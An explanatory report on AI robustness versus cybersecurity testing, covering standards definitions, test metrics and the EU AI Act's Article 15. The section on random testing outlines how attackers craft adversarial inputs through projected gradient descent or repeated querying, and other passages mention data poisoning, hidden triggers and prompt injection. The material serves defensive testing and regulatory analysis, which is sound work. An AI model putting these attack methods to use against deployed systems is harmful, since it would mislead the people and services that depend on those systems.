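# Robustness Across the AI Life Cycle and Its Relation to Cybersecurity Testing

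## What robustness and cybersecurity mean and how each is tested

In artificial intelligence (AI), robustness is a system's ability to keep its performance within stated limits under stated changes or disturbances. A camera system that reads road signs is robust to rain if it reads them about as well in rain as in sunshine. Cybersecurity means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its data, so that outsiders cannot read them, tamper with them or make them unavailable. To test for either, engineers spend much of their effort trying to make the system fail.

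A robustness tester usually works like a statistician, worsening the conditions, measuring how far performance falls, and comparing the fall with a limit. A security tester starts with what an attacker wants, and examines passwords, servers and suppliers as well as the model. The two kinds of testing overlap because machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from data, are vulnerable to adversarial examples. These are inputs altered to cause errors, such as a picture changed too slightly for a human to notice but enough to make the model name the wrong object. They are a robustness problem because they lower performance, and a security problem because someone makes them on purpose.

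### Robustness of what, and to what

A buyer learns very little from the word "robust" alone. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) break robustness into two questions: which aspect of performance must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what").

Whether a system counts as robust depends on the performance measure chosen beforehand. Take a filter that picks out harmless videos for children. Its precision is the share of the videos it lets through that are harmless, and its recall is the share of all harmless videos that it lets through. Tamponi and colleagues point out that precision matters more here, since losing some good videos is better than showing a bad one, while a shop that looks for thieves may accept false alarms and care more about recall. If the picture quality drops and the filter starts to block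 nearly everything, its precision may hold up while its recall collapses. The filter would then pass a robustness test based on precision but fail one based on recall.

The changes a system should withstand need to be defined with the same care, because they depend on its use. Protection against deliberate manipulation is crucial for a self-driving car but may hardly matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. A drop in performance can only be judged against a baseline, so Tamponi and colleagues assume a finished system with known performance under standard conditions. They also assume a limit on the acceptable drop, which is stricter when the stakes are higher.

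A system can also count as robust even if its model's own answers don't stay stable. In a draft on testing neural networks, ISO/IEC (2025), the two bodies behind many international technical standards, allow for robustness through organisation, in which the system detects that conditions are outside its range and hands control to a human operator. The tester then measures how reliably the system detects this. A car that reads signs badly in fog could pass such a test if it always detects the fog and hands control to the driver.

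### Where the official definitions put the attacker

The main public definitions agree that robustness is about stable performance. They part ways over attacks.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, links robustness to cybersecurity. Under Principle 1.4 of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024), AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, under normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. The OECD's explanatory page, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, defines robustness as the ability to "withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks". On a plain reading, this definition covers even ordinary hacking that doesn't touch the model.

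The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies robustness separately from security, though the two categories overlap. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, robustness comes under "valid and reliable" and means maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances". Adversarial examples come under "secure and resilient", along with model theft and data poisoning, which is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. NIST adds that resilience relates to robustness and covers both unexpected and adversarial use. NIST is now revising the framework and has published a preliminary draft of a separate cybersecurity profile for AI (NIST, 2025), in which securing the components of AI systems is one of three areas of work.

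ISO/IEC, by contrast, count resistance to attacks on the model as part of robustness. Their quality model for AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2023) makes robustness a part of reliability and defines it as keeping results correct "under any circumstances", including adversarial inputs and external interference. Their later draft on neural networks places adversarial robustness under "in-domain" robustness, meaning robustness to odd conditions inside the range the system was built for. That placement is debatable, since an image made by an attacker is hardly part of the intended range. Voting on the draft has closed, but ISO/IEC still list it as under development.

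*Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020), a report for the European Commission, grouped failures from rare cases and failures from malicious intent under reliability. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the Act later separated them, with unintended causes under robustness and deliberate ones under cybersecurity.

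These differences in classification can affect which team tests a model against attacks. A company that follows ISO/IEC would expect its robustness team to try them. A company that follows NIST's headings could leave them to its security team, which may know a lot about servers but nothing about neural networks. Each team could assume that the other has done the testing.

### Changes that nobody intended

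Natural robustness is robustness to changes nobody intended, such as weather, noise, new equipment or a changed population. Most failures of natural robustness come from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Adversarial robustness is robustness to inputs or data chosen to make the system fail.

Distribution shift has two forms that need different remedies. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer to any given input stays the same. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, which changes how the images look but not what counts as a broken rib. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes over time. Their example of film recommendations is close to concept drift, because the system's suggestions change people's tastes, and a viewer with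 the same record as last year now wants something else.

Covariate shift can happen just because the mix of users changes. ISO/IEC describe a speech recogniser built for equal numbers of men and women that ends up with 80% male speakers. If, to use invented numbers, the system gets 90% of men's sentences right and 96% of women's, its accuracy falls from 93% with equal numbers to 91.2% with the new mix, even though the model is the same and no recording is noisier.

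An operator can spot covariate shift from the inputs alone, since the new X-rays differ visibly from the old ones. Concept drift leaves the inputs looking normal, so the operator needs fresh correct answers to compare with the model's, and those may arrive months late or never.

### Three ways to measure the damage

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an input and $y$ the correct answer. The loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ is a number that grows as the model's answer $f(x)$ gets worse; in the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. $P$ is the distribution of the original data, that is, how often each pair of input and answer turns up there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs from that distribution. The expected loss on the original data is then

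$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

With the simple 0-or-1 loss this is just the error rate. For natural robustness the tester swaps $P$ for $Q$, the distribution of the shifted data (the same roads in fog, say), and leaves everything else alone:

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

The attacker needs a different formula. Let $\delta$ be a change to the input and $\Delta$ the set of changes the tester allows, for instance every change that moves no pixel's brightness by more than 3%. The worst-case loss is

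$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

Here $x+\delta$ is the input with the change added, and $\max$ selects the most harmful change in $\Delta$. Because the $\max$ is inside the average, the attacker, unlike fog, can look at each image and choose a separate change for it.

A hypothetical road-sign classifier correctly labels 95% of clean images, 88% of foggy images and 40% of images under attack, so its losses are 0.05, 0.12 and 0.60. Its accuracy falls by 7 percentage points in fog and by 55 under attack. If the buyer tolerates a drop of 10 points, the classifier is robust to fog but not to attack. A brochure that reported only the fog result would be accurate but would omit the failure under attack.

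If one day in ten is foggy, the 7-point drop in fog gives an average accuracy of 94.3%, which the operator can plan for. The same calculation isn't possible for the 55-point drop under attack, because nobody knows what share of images an attacker will target, and that share will probably rise if attacks are profitable. The 40% also depends on $\Delta$. Accuracy falls further if the attacker can make larger changes, so a figure for accuracy under attack is close to useless without a description of the permitted changes.

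A developer also cannot minimise all three losses at once. In slides on the subject, Vassilev of NIST lists accuracy and adversarial robustness among the pairs of properties that no one can maximise together. Tamponi and colleagues mention that batch normalisation, a standard training technique that rescales the signals inside a network, improves accuracy but also makes some models easier to attack.

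### What counts as passing a robustness test

ISO/IEC (2021) describe the usual procedure for testing robustness in an overview of methods for neural networks. The testers state the robustness goals and metrics, write a test protocol, run the tests, analyse the results with those metrics, interpret them and decide whether the system meets the goals. If it doesn't, they go back to whichever step was at fault, which can mean changing the goals themselves.

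In the ISO/IEC draft, testers measure a system's performance under expected and unexpected conditions, and call it robust in that respect if the drop is smaller than a limit fixed beforehand. When testers understand a type of change well enough to produce it by machine, they can instead count how often it alters the system's output. For a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative, they can swap neighbouring letters at random to imitate typing errors and compare the program's judgements before and after. The system passes if the share of changed judgements is under the limit. This method does not require knowing the correct answers.

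In the ISO/IEC method for testing against attacks, the tester sets the largest change allowed to an input and counts how often the model gets the altered inputs wrong. This estimates the worst-case loss described above.

No finite set of tests can show that a system meets a definition of robustness that includes the words "under any circumstances". In practice, testers replace the phrase with a list of changes and a limit for each. This means specifying what should be robust and to what, and it gives whoever writes the list considerable influence over what counts as robust.

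### Why random tests miss what an attacker finds

Suppose a model fails on one input in a million, and a tester runs it on 100,000 inputs drawn at random. The chance that it gets every one of them right is

$$(1-0.000001)^{100{,}000}\approx 0.905,$$

so the chance of meeting even a single failure is about 9.5%. Nine times out of ten the tester will report a clean sheet. For a 95% chance of seeing one failure, the tester would need about three million inputs.

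A test with no failures still supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in ordinary use is below roughly 3 in 100,000, which is good enough for many products. But that rate applies only to the mix of inputs tested, and an attacker sends a different mix. An attacker who has found one failing input can make the model fail every time by sending it again.

An attacker can find an input that makes the model fail much more easily than the odds in random testing suggest, because the attacker uses the result of each try to improve the next. With a copy of the model, the attacker can calculate which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, take a small step that way, and repeat, pulling the image back whenever it strays outside the permitted changes. This is projected gradient descent, one of the methods that ISO/IEC name for finding such inputs. Without a copy, the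 attacker can send the model many variants of an image and keep the ones that lower its confidence.

Using an attacker's methods helps testers, but a failed attack is ambiguous. There may be no harmful change to find, or the search may have been too weak to find one. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and a better attack can later lower it. A random sample of foggy images, by contrast, gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy in fog, with a known margin of error.

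ISO/IEC (2023), introducing their standard on formal methods, explain that statistics can demonstrate stable performance, but proving it takes formal analysis, a mathematical argument about every input in a defined region. This is difficult for large inputs such as images, which have many thousands of pixels. ISO/IEC acknowledge in their 2021 overview that formal approaches usually need approximations to cope, and that tests are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee anything. The draft on statistical methods includes a technique from reliability engineering that falls between testing and proof. The tester breaks a very rare failure into a chain of less rare steps towards it, so that one chance in a million becomes, for example, six stages of one in ten. The technique is statistical, but it searches for failures somewhat as an attacker does.

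### What cybersecurity protects and how people test it

An attacker can compromise any of the three properties in the definition of cybersecurity. Confidentiality fails when an attacker copies a model's weights (the numbers it learns during training) or recovers private records from its training data. Integrity fails when someone alters data, code or outputs without permission. Availability fails when legitimate users cannot get a timely answer, for instance because an attacker has flooded the service with requests.

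Researchers who study attacks on machine learning use "integrity" and "availability" in a slightly broader sense than usual. According to the OECD's summary, NIST's (2025) taxonomy sorts these attacks by the property under attack (availability, integrity or privacy) and by the attacker's access and knowledge. It counts a wrong answer provoked by an attacker as an integrity violation, even if nobody changed a file. Poisoning can violate either integrity or availability, according to GovCIO Media's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats*, and availability poisoning degrades the model on all inputs. A server administrator would find this use of "availability" strange, because the service still runs and responds promptly.

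Security testers have four main instruments, and they differ in what goes in, what comes out and what counts as a pass.

A vulnerability scan is the cheapest cybersecurity test. The tester gives a program a list of machines or software packages, and the program compares them with a database of known weaknesses and lists any matches, usually with severity scores. The organisation passes if it has repaired every weakness above an agreed severity. The great advantage of a scan is that it can run every night. However, it finds only weaknesses already in the database, so it would not detect that a model misreads a sign with a sticker on it.

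A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The client supplies written permission, a scope, a time limit and ideally a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. The testers report the break-ins they achieved, with steps that the client's engineers can repeat. There is no natural pass mark, so clients commonly settle for having no serious findings open after the testers have checked the repairs. A report with no findings may mean that the system is strong or that the testers had too little time.

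A red team also plays the attacker, but with wider aims and fewer fixed steps. It is given a goal, such as "obtain the customer database", and may deceive staff or walk into the building to reach it, often without the defenders knowing that a test is under way. It then reports the route it took and when, if ever, anyone noticed. The defenders pass if the team does not reach its goal, or if they catch it in time. AI developers also use "red teaming" in a narrower sense, for people trying to talk a model into forbidden behaviour. The result is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

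Certification checks a product or organisation against a fixed list of requirements. The applicant submits documents, test reports and sometimes the product itself. If an assessor finds that every requirement is met, they issue a certificate for that product or organisation, usually for a stated period. According to Hamon and colleagues, the EU's Cybersecurity Act established an EU-wide certification framework for digital products, services and processes. A certificate is the only one of these results that a customer can understand without technical knowledge, but it is the slowest to change when attackers learn something new.

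Unlike robustness tests, most security tests report findings without a failure rate. A penetration tester who gets in once has shown that a breach is possible, and the percentage of random attempts that would have succeeded is irrelevant.

### Risks from design to retirement

A system's life cycle runs from design to retirement. The OECD and ISO/IEC divide it into slightly different phases, and the OECD notes that the phases often repeat and need not follow in order. Both robustness and security problems can arise in any phase.

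| Phase | A robustness risk | A security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The team leaves night driving out of the intended conditions | The threat model omits a supplier or an insider |
| Data collection | One hospital's scanner supplies nearly all the images | An outsider plants poisoned examples |
| Training | The model relies on backgrounds that will differ elsewhere | A tampered software library adds a hidden trigger |
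| Testing | The test data resemble the training data too closely | Testers try only weak attacks and report strength |
| Deployment | Coarser arithmetic on a small chip changes some answers | The public interface goes live with a default password |
| Operation | Concept drift makes old answers wrong | Attackers send adversarial examples or flood the service |
| Updating | The new version fails on cases the old one handled | An attacker slips a malicious update into the supply chain |
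| Retirement | Records of past failures vanish, and the successor repeats them | Weights and working passwords stay on discarded servers |

The deployment row is the least obvious. Engineers often store a network's numbers less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware, and ISO/IEC want a new check afterwards that the system still meets its thresholds. For systems that keep learning in use, they require tests on both new and previous data, to guard against the risk in the updating row. They also want a final robustness assessment at retirement, to help whoever builds the replacement.

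How often to test in between is a matter of judgement. ISO/IEC base the frequency on the risk, and expect operators to keep collecting representative data and to apply the same thresholds as before release. For security, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in June in support of continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its taxonomy, which focuses on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and classifies attacks partly by life-cycle stage. The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

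### The overlap and what lies outside it

Robustness and cybersecurity overlap in attacks on a model's behaviour. These include adversarial examples, data poisoning and prompt injection, in which someone places text in a language model's input so that the model follows an outsider's instructions. A robustness tester can measure the drop in performance that each attack causes, but because the drop is deliberate, testing also calls for a threat model. Nolte and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as one aspect of cybersecurity, while ISO/IEC describe it as one aspect of robustness. Both can be right because adversarial robustness belongs to both fields.

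Attacks through a system's normal inputs are difficult for traditional security to handle. NIST calls a system secure if it keeps confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign to mislead an AI system has gained no unauthorised access, since the system's camera is supposed to look at signs. Passwords and firewalls cannot stop such an attack, and there may be no faulty line of code to repair afterwards.

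Outside the overlap, only robustness testing covers unintended changes, such as the fog, the new X-ray machine, or a population that gradually stops resembling the training data. Even a flawless penetration test doesn't measure how a model handles these changes. Theft, intrusion and outages are matters for cybersecurity alone. If an attacker copied the hypothetical sign classifier's weights or took its server down, its measured accuracy would still be 95% on clean images and 88% in fog, although nobody could use the model while the server was down.

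## The EU AI Act: separate duties for robustness and cybersecurity in one article

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, makes both robustness and cybersecurity legal duties. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places few or no requirements on most other systems. Its strictest requirements for permitted uses apply to high-risk systems, which Nolte and colleagues summarise as two groups. The first is products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, and safety components of those products. The second is systems that pose a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, is responsible for compliance.

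The article contains no test methods or pass marks. This is usual in EU product law, where the legislature states essential requirements and standards bodies work out the details. If a company follows a harmonised standard (a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal), regulators presume that it meets the legal requirement the standard covers.

### What the five paragraphs require

Paragraph 1 of *Article 15*, available in full on the European Commission's website, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance in all three throughout the life cycle. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it names only accuracy and robustness, not cybersecurity, perhaps because security tests mostly produce findings rather than rates.

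Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't define accuracy, and Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider may choose the metric. But an annex calls for separate accuracy figures for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. As with the video filter for children, the choice of metric can decide whether a system counts as robust. Nolte and colleagues want researchers to study "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks the metric that falls least.

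Paragraph 4 covers robustness. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, especially those arising from contact with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures. They may use redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. For example, a simple rule-based program could take over when the model fails. This is close to what ISO/IEC call robustness through organisation.

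The same paragraph covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. If a credit-scoring model rejects everyone from one district, its records will not show who would have repaid, so retraining on them can entrench the original mistake. Providers of systems that keep learning while in use must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. Paragraph 4 does not mention feedback loops in models that developers train once and do not update, although such a model's outputs can also change how the people it assesses behave, making its later predictions about them wrong. Nolte and colleagues think that providers may still have to address these loops under paragraph 1, because the loops can lower accuracy.

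Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. Systems must be resilient to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". These measures should cover prevention, detection and response. The duty extends beyond the model, as Recital 76, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also mentions attacks on the underlying computer infrastructure, according to the copy kept by the data-protection firm DATUREX (2024).

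"Model flaws" is the only item on the list that is not an attack. Nolte and colleagues find no established counterpart to the term in machine-learning research and suggest reading it as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. The term probably comes from Hamon and colleagues, who used it in 2020 for inherent weaknesses in the mathematics of learning, alongside data poisoning and adversarial examples. Their example was a model architecture known to be sensitive to noise, which an attacker could exploit to fool the system. Sensitivity to noise is also a standard robustness problem, so this weakness falls under both paragraphs even without an attack.

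The Act doesn't explain which vulnerabilities are AI-specific. Nolte and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which one replaces the AI model with a program that follows hand-written rules and checks whether the vulnerability disappears. A default password on the server would remain, so it is an ordinary vulnerability. Exposure to poisoned training data is AI-specific because the replacement program has no training data.

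### One missed fracture with two possible causes

Nolte and colleagues read the Act as dividing the two duties by whether a disruption is intentional, which puts natural robustness under paragraph 4 and adversarial robustness under paragraph 5. They offer this as a simple model for explaining the law, and accept that the legal terms "robustness" and "cybersecurity" can both cover other things.

Suppose a hypothetical program that reads X-rays misses a broken wrist because of faint grain in the image. The miss is a robustness failure under paragraph 4 if the grain came from an ageing detector. If somebody broke into the hospital's image archive and added the same grain, the same miss is a cybersecurity failure under paragraph 5.

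Sometimes the pattern of the grain would give the attacker away. Suppose the miss occurs only if 100 particular pixels each shift in a particular direction, and detector noise moves every pixel up or down independently with equal chance. Noise would then produce the pattern once in

$$2^{100}\approx 1.3\times 10^{30}$$

images, which is to say never. An investigator who found it could safely assume an attack. A blurred patch would settle nothing, and the investigator would have to turn to the archive's access logs and the detector's service record.

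Before release, the cause of the grain matters less because the provider has both duties and must prepare for both kinds, and one repair, such as retraining on grainy images, may help with both. The tests still differ, because random noise would almost never produce the 100-pixel pattern. After an incident, the cause matters a good deal because the two paragraphs set different levels of protection and name different measures.

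Some cases are also hard to classify by intention. Suppose a job applicant fills her CV with phrases she has heard a hiring program ranks highly. Because she acts on purpose, a division by intention would put her under paragraph 5. But that paragraph concerns "unauthorised" third parties and recital 76 "malicious" ones, and she is arguably neither, since anyone may apply for the job and she means no harm. Paragraph 4, which mentions interaction with people, might fit better. Employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas, so providers of hiring software will have to decide which team handles such cases.

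### How attacks moved from robustness to cybersecurity

The division is fairly recent. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the conceptual basis of the Act. The guidelines' principle of "technical robustness and safety" included resilience to attack but, according to Nolte and colleagues, did not mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 White Paper still put attacks under "robustness and accuracy". The 2021 proposal for the Act was the first official document to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and moved resilience against attacks to cybersecurity.

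Recital 27 of the Act refers back to the 2019 guidelines and still includes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance under "technical robustness". Recitals aren't strictly binding, but the EU's Court of Justice gives them a lot of weight. A lawyer could therefore cite Recital 27 to argue that robustness in the Act includes adversarial robustness.

In a 2020 report from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, Hamon and colleagues proposed standardised methods for assessing the robustness of AI models. These methods would establish the range of conditions in which a model can be used, given its training data, mathematical type and context. At the time, attacks still counted as a robustness matter.

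They also proposed a single certificate for robustness and cybersecurity, modelled on the EU's Cybersecurity Act and based mainly on a risk assessment and extensive testing. The risk assessment would cover the system's effects on its surroundings as well as threats from adversaries. Testers would identify vulnerabilities and their possible impact, consider unusual cases in which the system could fail, and demonstrate its performance on several datasets, including some from outside the training process.

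Hamon and colleagues foresaw two difficulties. A system that keeps learning may behave radically differently after a few updates, so they raised the possibility of an expiry date for certificates. Machine-learning practitioners mostly come from statistics and mathematical modelling and often don't know standard security procedures. To help them, the researchers suggested a catalogue of known AI vulnerabilities and attack techniques, like the one the US non-profit MITRE maintains for conventional hacking.

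### What the wording leaves open

The Cybersecurity Act, a separate EU regulation from 2019, defines cybersecurity more broadly than Article 15 implies. Its definition covers all activities needed to protect networks, information systems and the people affected by cyber threats, and a cyber threat can be any event that might damage or disrupt them. A burst water pipe above a server room would seem to count. Nolte and colleagues call the AI Act's split between robustness and cybersecurity artificial, and point out that it conflicts with another part of the Act, which accepts Cybersecurity Act certificates as evidence of compliance. This suggests that the wider definition applies.

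The article is also unclear about the level of protection it requires. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which sounds stricter. Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its detailed version, so for robustness "appropriate" means "as resilient as possible". For cybersecurity, the system need only be "resilient", with solutions appropriate to the risks. They conclude that the robustness duty is slightly stricter, and suggest this is because providers have more control over errors and faults than over attackers.

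That justification is only partly convincing. The maker of the X-ray program cannot control the age of a hospital's detector or its mix of patients. An attacker can do more damage than noise by repeating a successful attack at will, yet the stricter wording applies to noise. In practice the difference in strictness may be small, because for both duties other articles require the provider to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and to balance the requirements against one another. They also allow some remaining risk, which is reasonable because nobody can anticipate every attack.

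Paragraph 4 requires both technical and organisational measures, whereas paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Having a radiologist recheck every doubtful image clearly counts towards robustness, but it is unclear whether it counts towards cybersecurity. Other EU laws on data protection and network security explicitly require both kinds of measure. Nolte and colleagues note that the problem is less serious than it looks, because organisations that use high-risk systems must take technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions.

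Article 15 applies to AI systems, but most machine-learning research tests models. A system also includes sensors, databases, user interfaces and any filters before or after the model. The Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), which analyses the proposal, concludes that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the system as a whole and not directly to its components, so a provider can make up for a weak model with protection elsewhere. Nolte and colleagues read the final Act differently. They think it requires a separate assessment of each component, from which the assessor derives the result for the whole system.

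Combining component results is much safer for robustness than for security. Suppose the X-ray model misses fractures in 5% of noisy images, and a quality filter catches nine in ten of the images the model would get wrong. Then only 0.5% of noisy images lead to a miss that reaches the doctor. But an attacker can look for an image that passes the filter and also fools the model, and use that kind of image every time. The 0.5% doesn't measure the risk from this attacker, so a security tester has to attack the filter and the model together.

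The Joint Research Centre also warned that protection outside the model will not always be enough. For some high-risk systems built on emerging AI technologies, it may not be feasible to comply with the cybersecurity requirement. Providers would have to redesign these systems or keep them out of the EU market.

Finally, the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent". It uses "lifetime" elsewhere, and Nolte and colleagues can't tell whether that means the same as "lifecycle". "Lifetime" might cover only the years of operation, and "lifecycle" everything from design to decommissioning. But the Act exempts systems from its requirements during development and testing, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. One way to reconcile this exemption with the broad meaning of "lifecycle" is to have developers plan for Article 15 during design but not have to meet it yet.

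For "consistent", Nolte and colleagues consider the variance, a common measure of how much a number fluctuates. If $a_t$ is the system's accuracy in period $t$, $\bar a$ its average and $T$ the number of periods, then

$$s^2=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(a_t-\bar a)^2.$$

A low variance could count as consistent performance, though they add that the acceptable level depends on the context. Variance also doesn't show whether scores are falling. In an invented example, one system scores 96, 95, 94 and 93% in four successive quarters, for a variance of 1.25. Another scores 94, 98, 95 and 97%, for a variance of 2.5. The first system has the lower variance and so counts as more consistent, although it is getting steadily worse, as systems do under concept drift. A usable standard would need at least a minimum score and a check on the trend. Robustness would need the same test, since a system's accuracy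 on noisy images can decline while its accuracy on clean ones stays the same.

### Certificates that cover cybersecurity alone

Apart from harmonised standards, a provider has two ways to benefit from cybersecurity work done under other laws. The first is Article 42(2) of the AI Act. If a system has a certificate or statement of conformity under a Cybersecurity Act scheme, regulators presume that it meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as that document covers them.

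The second goes through the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on products with digital elements, such as baby monitors and apps. If a high-risk AI system is also such a product, its declaration of conformity under that law can serve as evidence of cybersecurity under the AI Act. Under recital 77 of the AI Act, also in DATUREX's copy, the underlying risk assessment should cover attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's behaviour, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks. An assessor following this recital would examine, for example, what happens if an intruder alters X-rays in the archive.

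Neither route shows that the system is robust in the Act's sense. The presumption in Article 42(2) covers only cybersecurity, as do the requirements in Article 1 of the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). Where a product goes through the Cyber Resilience Act's own assessment, recital 78 leaves all other aspects to the AI Act's internal control procedure, in which the provider checks its own system (DATUREX also reproduces this recital). The X-ray program could therefore complete either route before anyone had tested it on images from a second hospital.

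Because the Cybersecurity Act's definition includes accidents, a certification scheme could require a test of how the system recovers from a power failure, and the result would also be useful evidence of redundancy under paragraph 4. The legal presumption would still cover only cybersecurity, so the provider would have to present the robustness evidence separately.

### The largest models have no robustness duty

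General-purpose models, such as large language models, have their own chapter in the Act. Article 55 applies to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Their providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and must conduct and document adversarial testing, for example with red teams. Providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no cybersecurity duty under the Act.

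Article 55 doesn't mention robustness. Nolte and colleagues found no equivalent of Article 15(4) for general-purpose models of any size, so the Act doesn't require the models themselves to withstand noisy data or distribution shift. The Act doesn't explain this omission. Nolte and colleagues suspect it resulted from the politics of the negotiations, since the first draft did not address these models, which attracted wide media attention only later in the process.

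A better defence of the omission is that a general-purpose model has no single task, so there is no fixed performance to keep stable until someone builds a product with it. Once a company turns the model into a hiring tool, Article 15 applies to the tool. But the company is then responsible for the robustness of a model that it can test but cannot repair. If the model's provider releases a new version that ranks CVs differently, the tool's results may change overnight without the provider breaching any robustness duty.

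The division by intention is also less clear here. Recital 115, which explains the cybersecurity duty, lists "accidental model leakage" beside theft and cyberattacks, so an employee who carelessly publishes a model's weights causes a cybersecurity problem without intending harm. It is also unclear whether "adequate" protection in Article 55 means less than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. Nolte and colleagues point out that the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use one word for both, which suggests the difference in the English text is accidental.

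### When the duties apply

The EU has postponed Article 15 of the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July. The regulation's second recital gives the late preparation of standards as one reason. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products. The law firm Cooley calculates these delays at 16 and 12 months. The main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the first of these dates, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

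| Rules | Robustness duty | Cybersecurity duty | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55: largest general-purpose models | No | Yes | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 15: stand-alone high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | No | Yes | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15: high-risk systems in products | Yes | Yes | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

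As of December 2026, providers of the largest models have a cybersecurity duty under the AI Act, but no provider yet has a robustness duty under Article 15 or Article 55. The harmonised standards aren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, on quality management.

The amendment also stops most high-risk rules from applying directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission is to write health and safety requirements for such AI under the EU's Machinery Regulation. For other products, the Commission may limit particular requirements of the AI Act where product law already gives equivalent protection. If it did so for medical devices, part of the robustness duty for the X-ray program might fall under medical-device law.

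The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 15, but providers will have to wait for them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), from May, cover Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. A company can use them to work out whether Article 15 applies to its product, but not how much noise the product must tolerate.

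According to Cooley, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without new obligations as long as the design stays materially the same. A significant design change brings the full set of duties, which could discourage repairs. For example, a hiring program from 2027 could grow less accurate every year as the job market changes, and its provider would have no duties under Article 15 while it left the design alone. If a thorough retraining counted as a significant change, fixing the program would bring it under the article for the first time.

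## European draft standards: how the two kinds of test are specified

Article 15 contains no test methods, so the European Commission has asked the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, to supply them. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) counts over 300 experts from more than 20 countries on their joint AI committee.

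The Commission's request treats robustness and cybersecurity as separate duties. Robustness is item 7, according to a call for experts in StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, and cybersecurity is item 8, according to a work proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body. Different working groups of the committee handle the two items, and the cybersecurity group is well ahead.

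### From circumstances to measures

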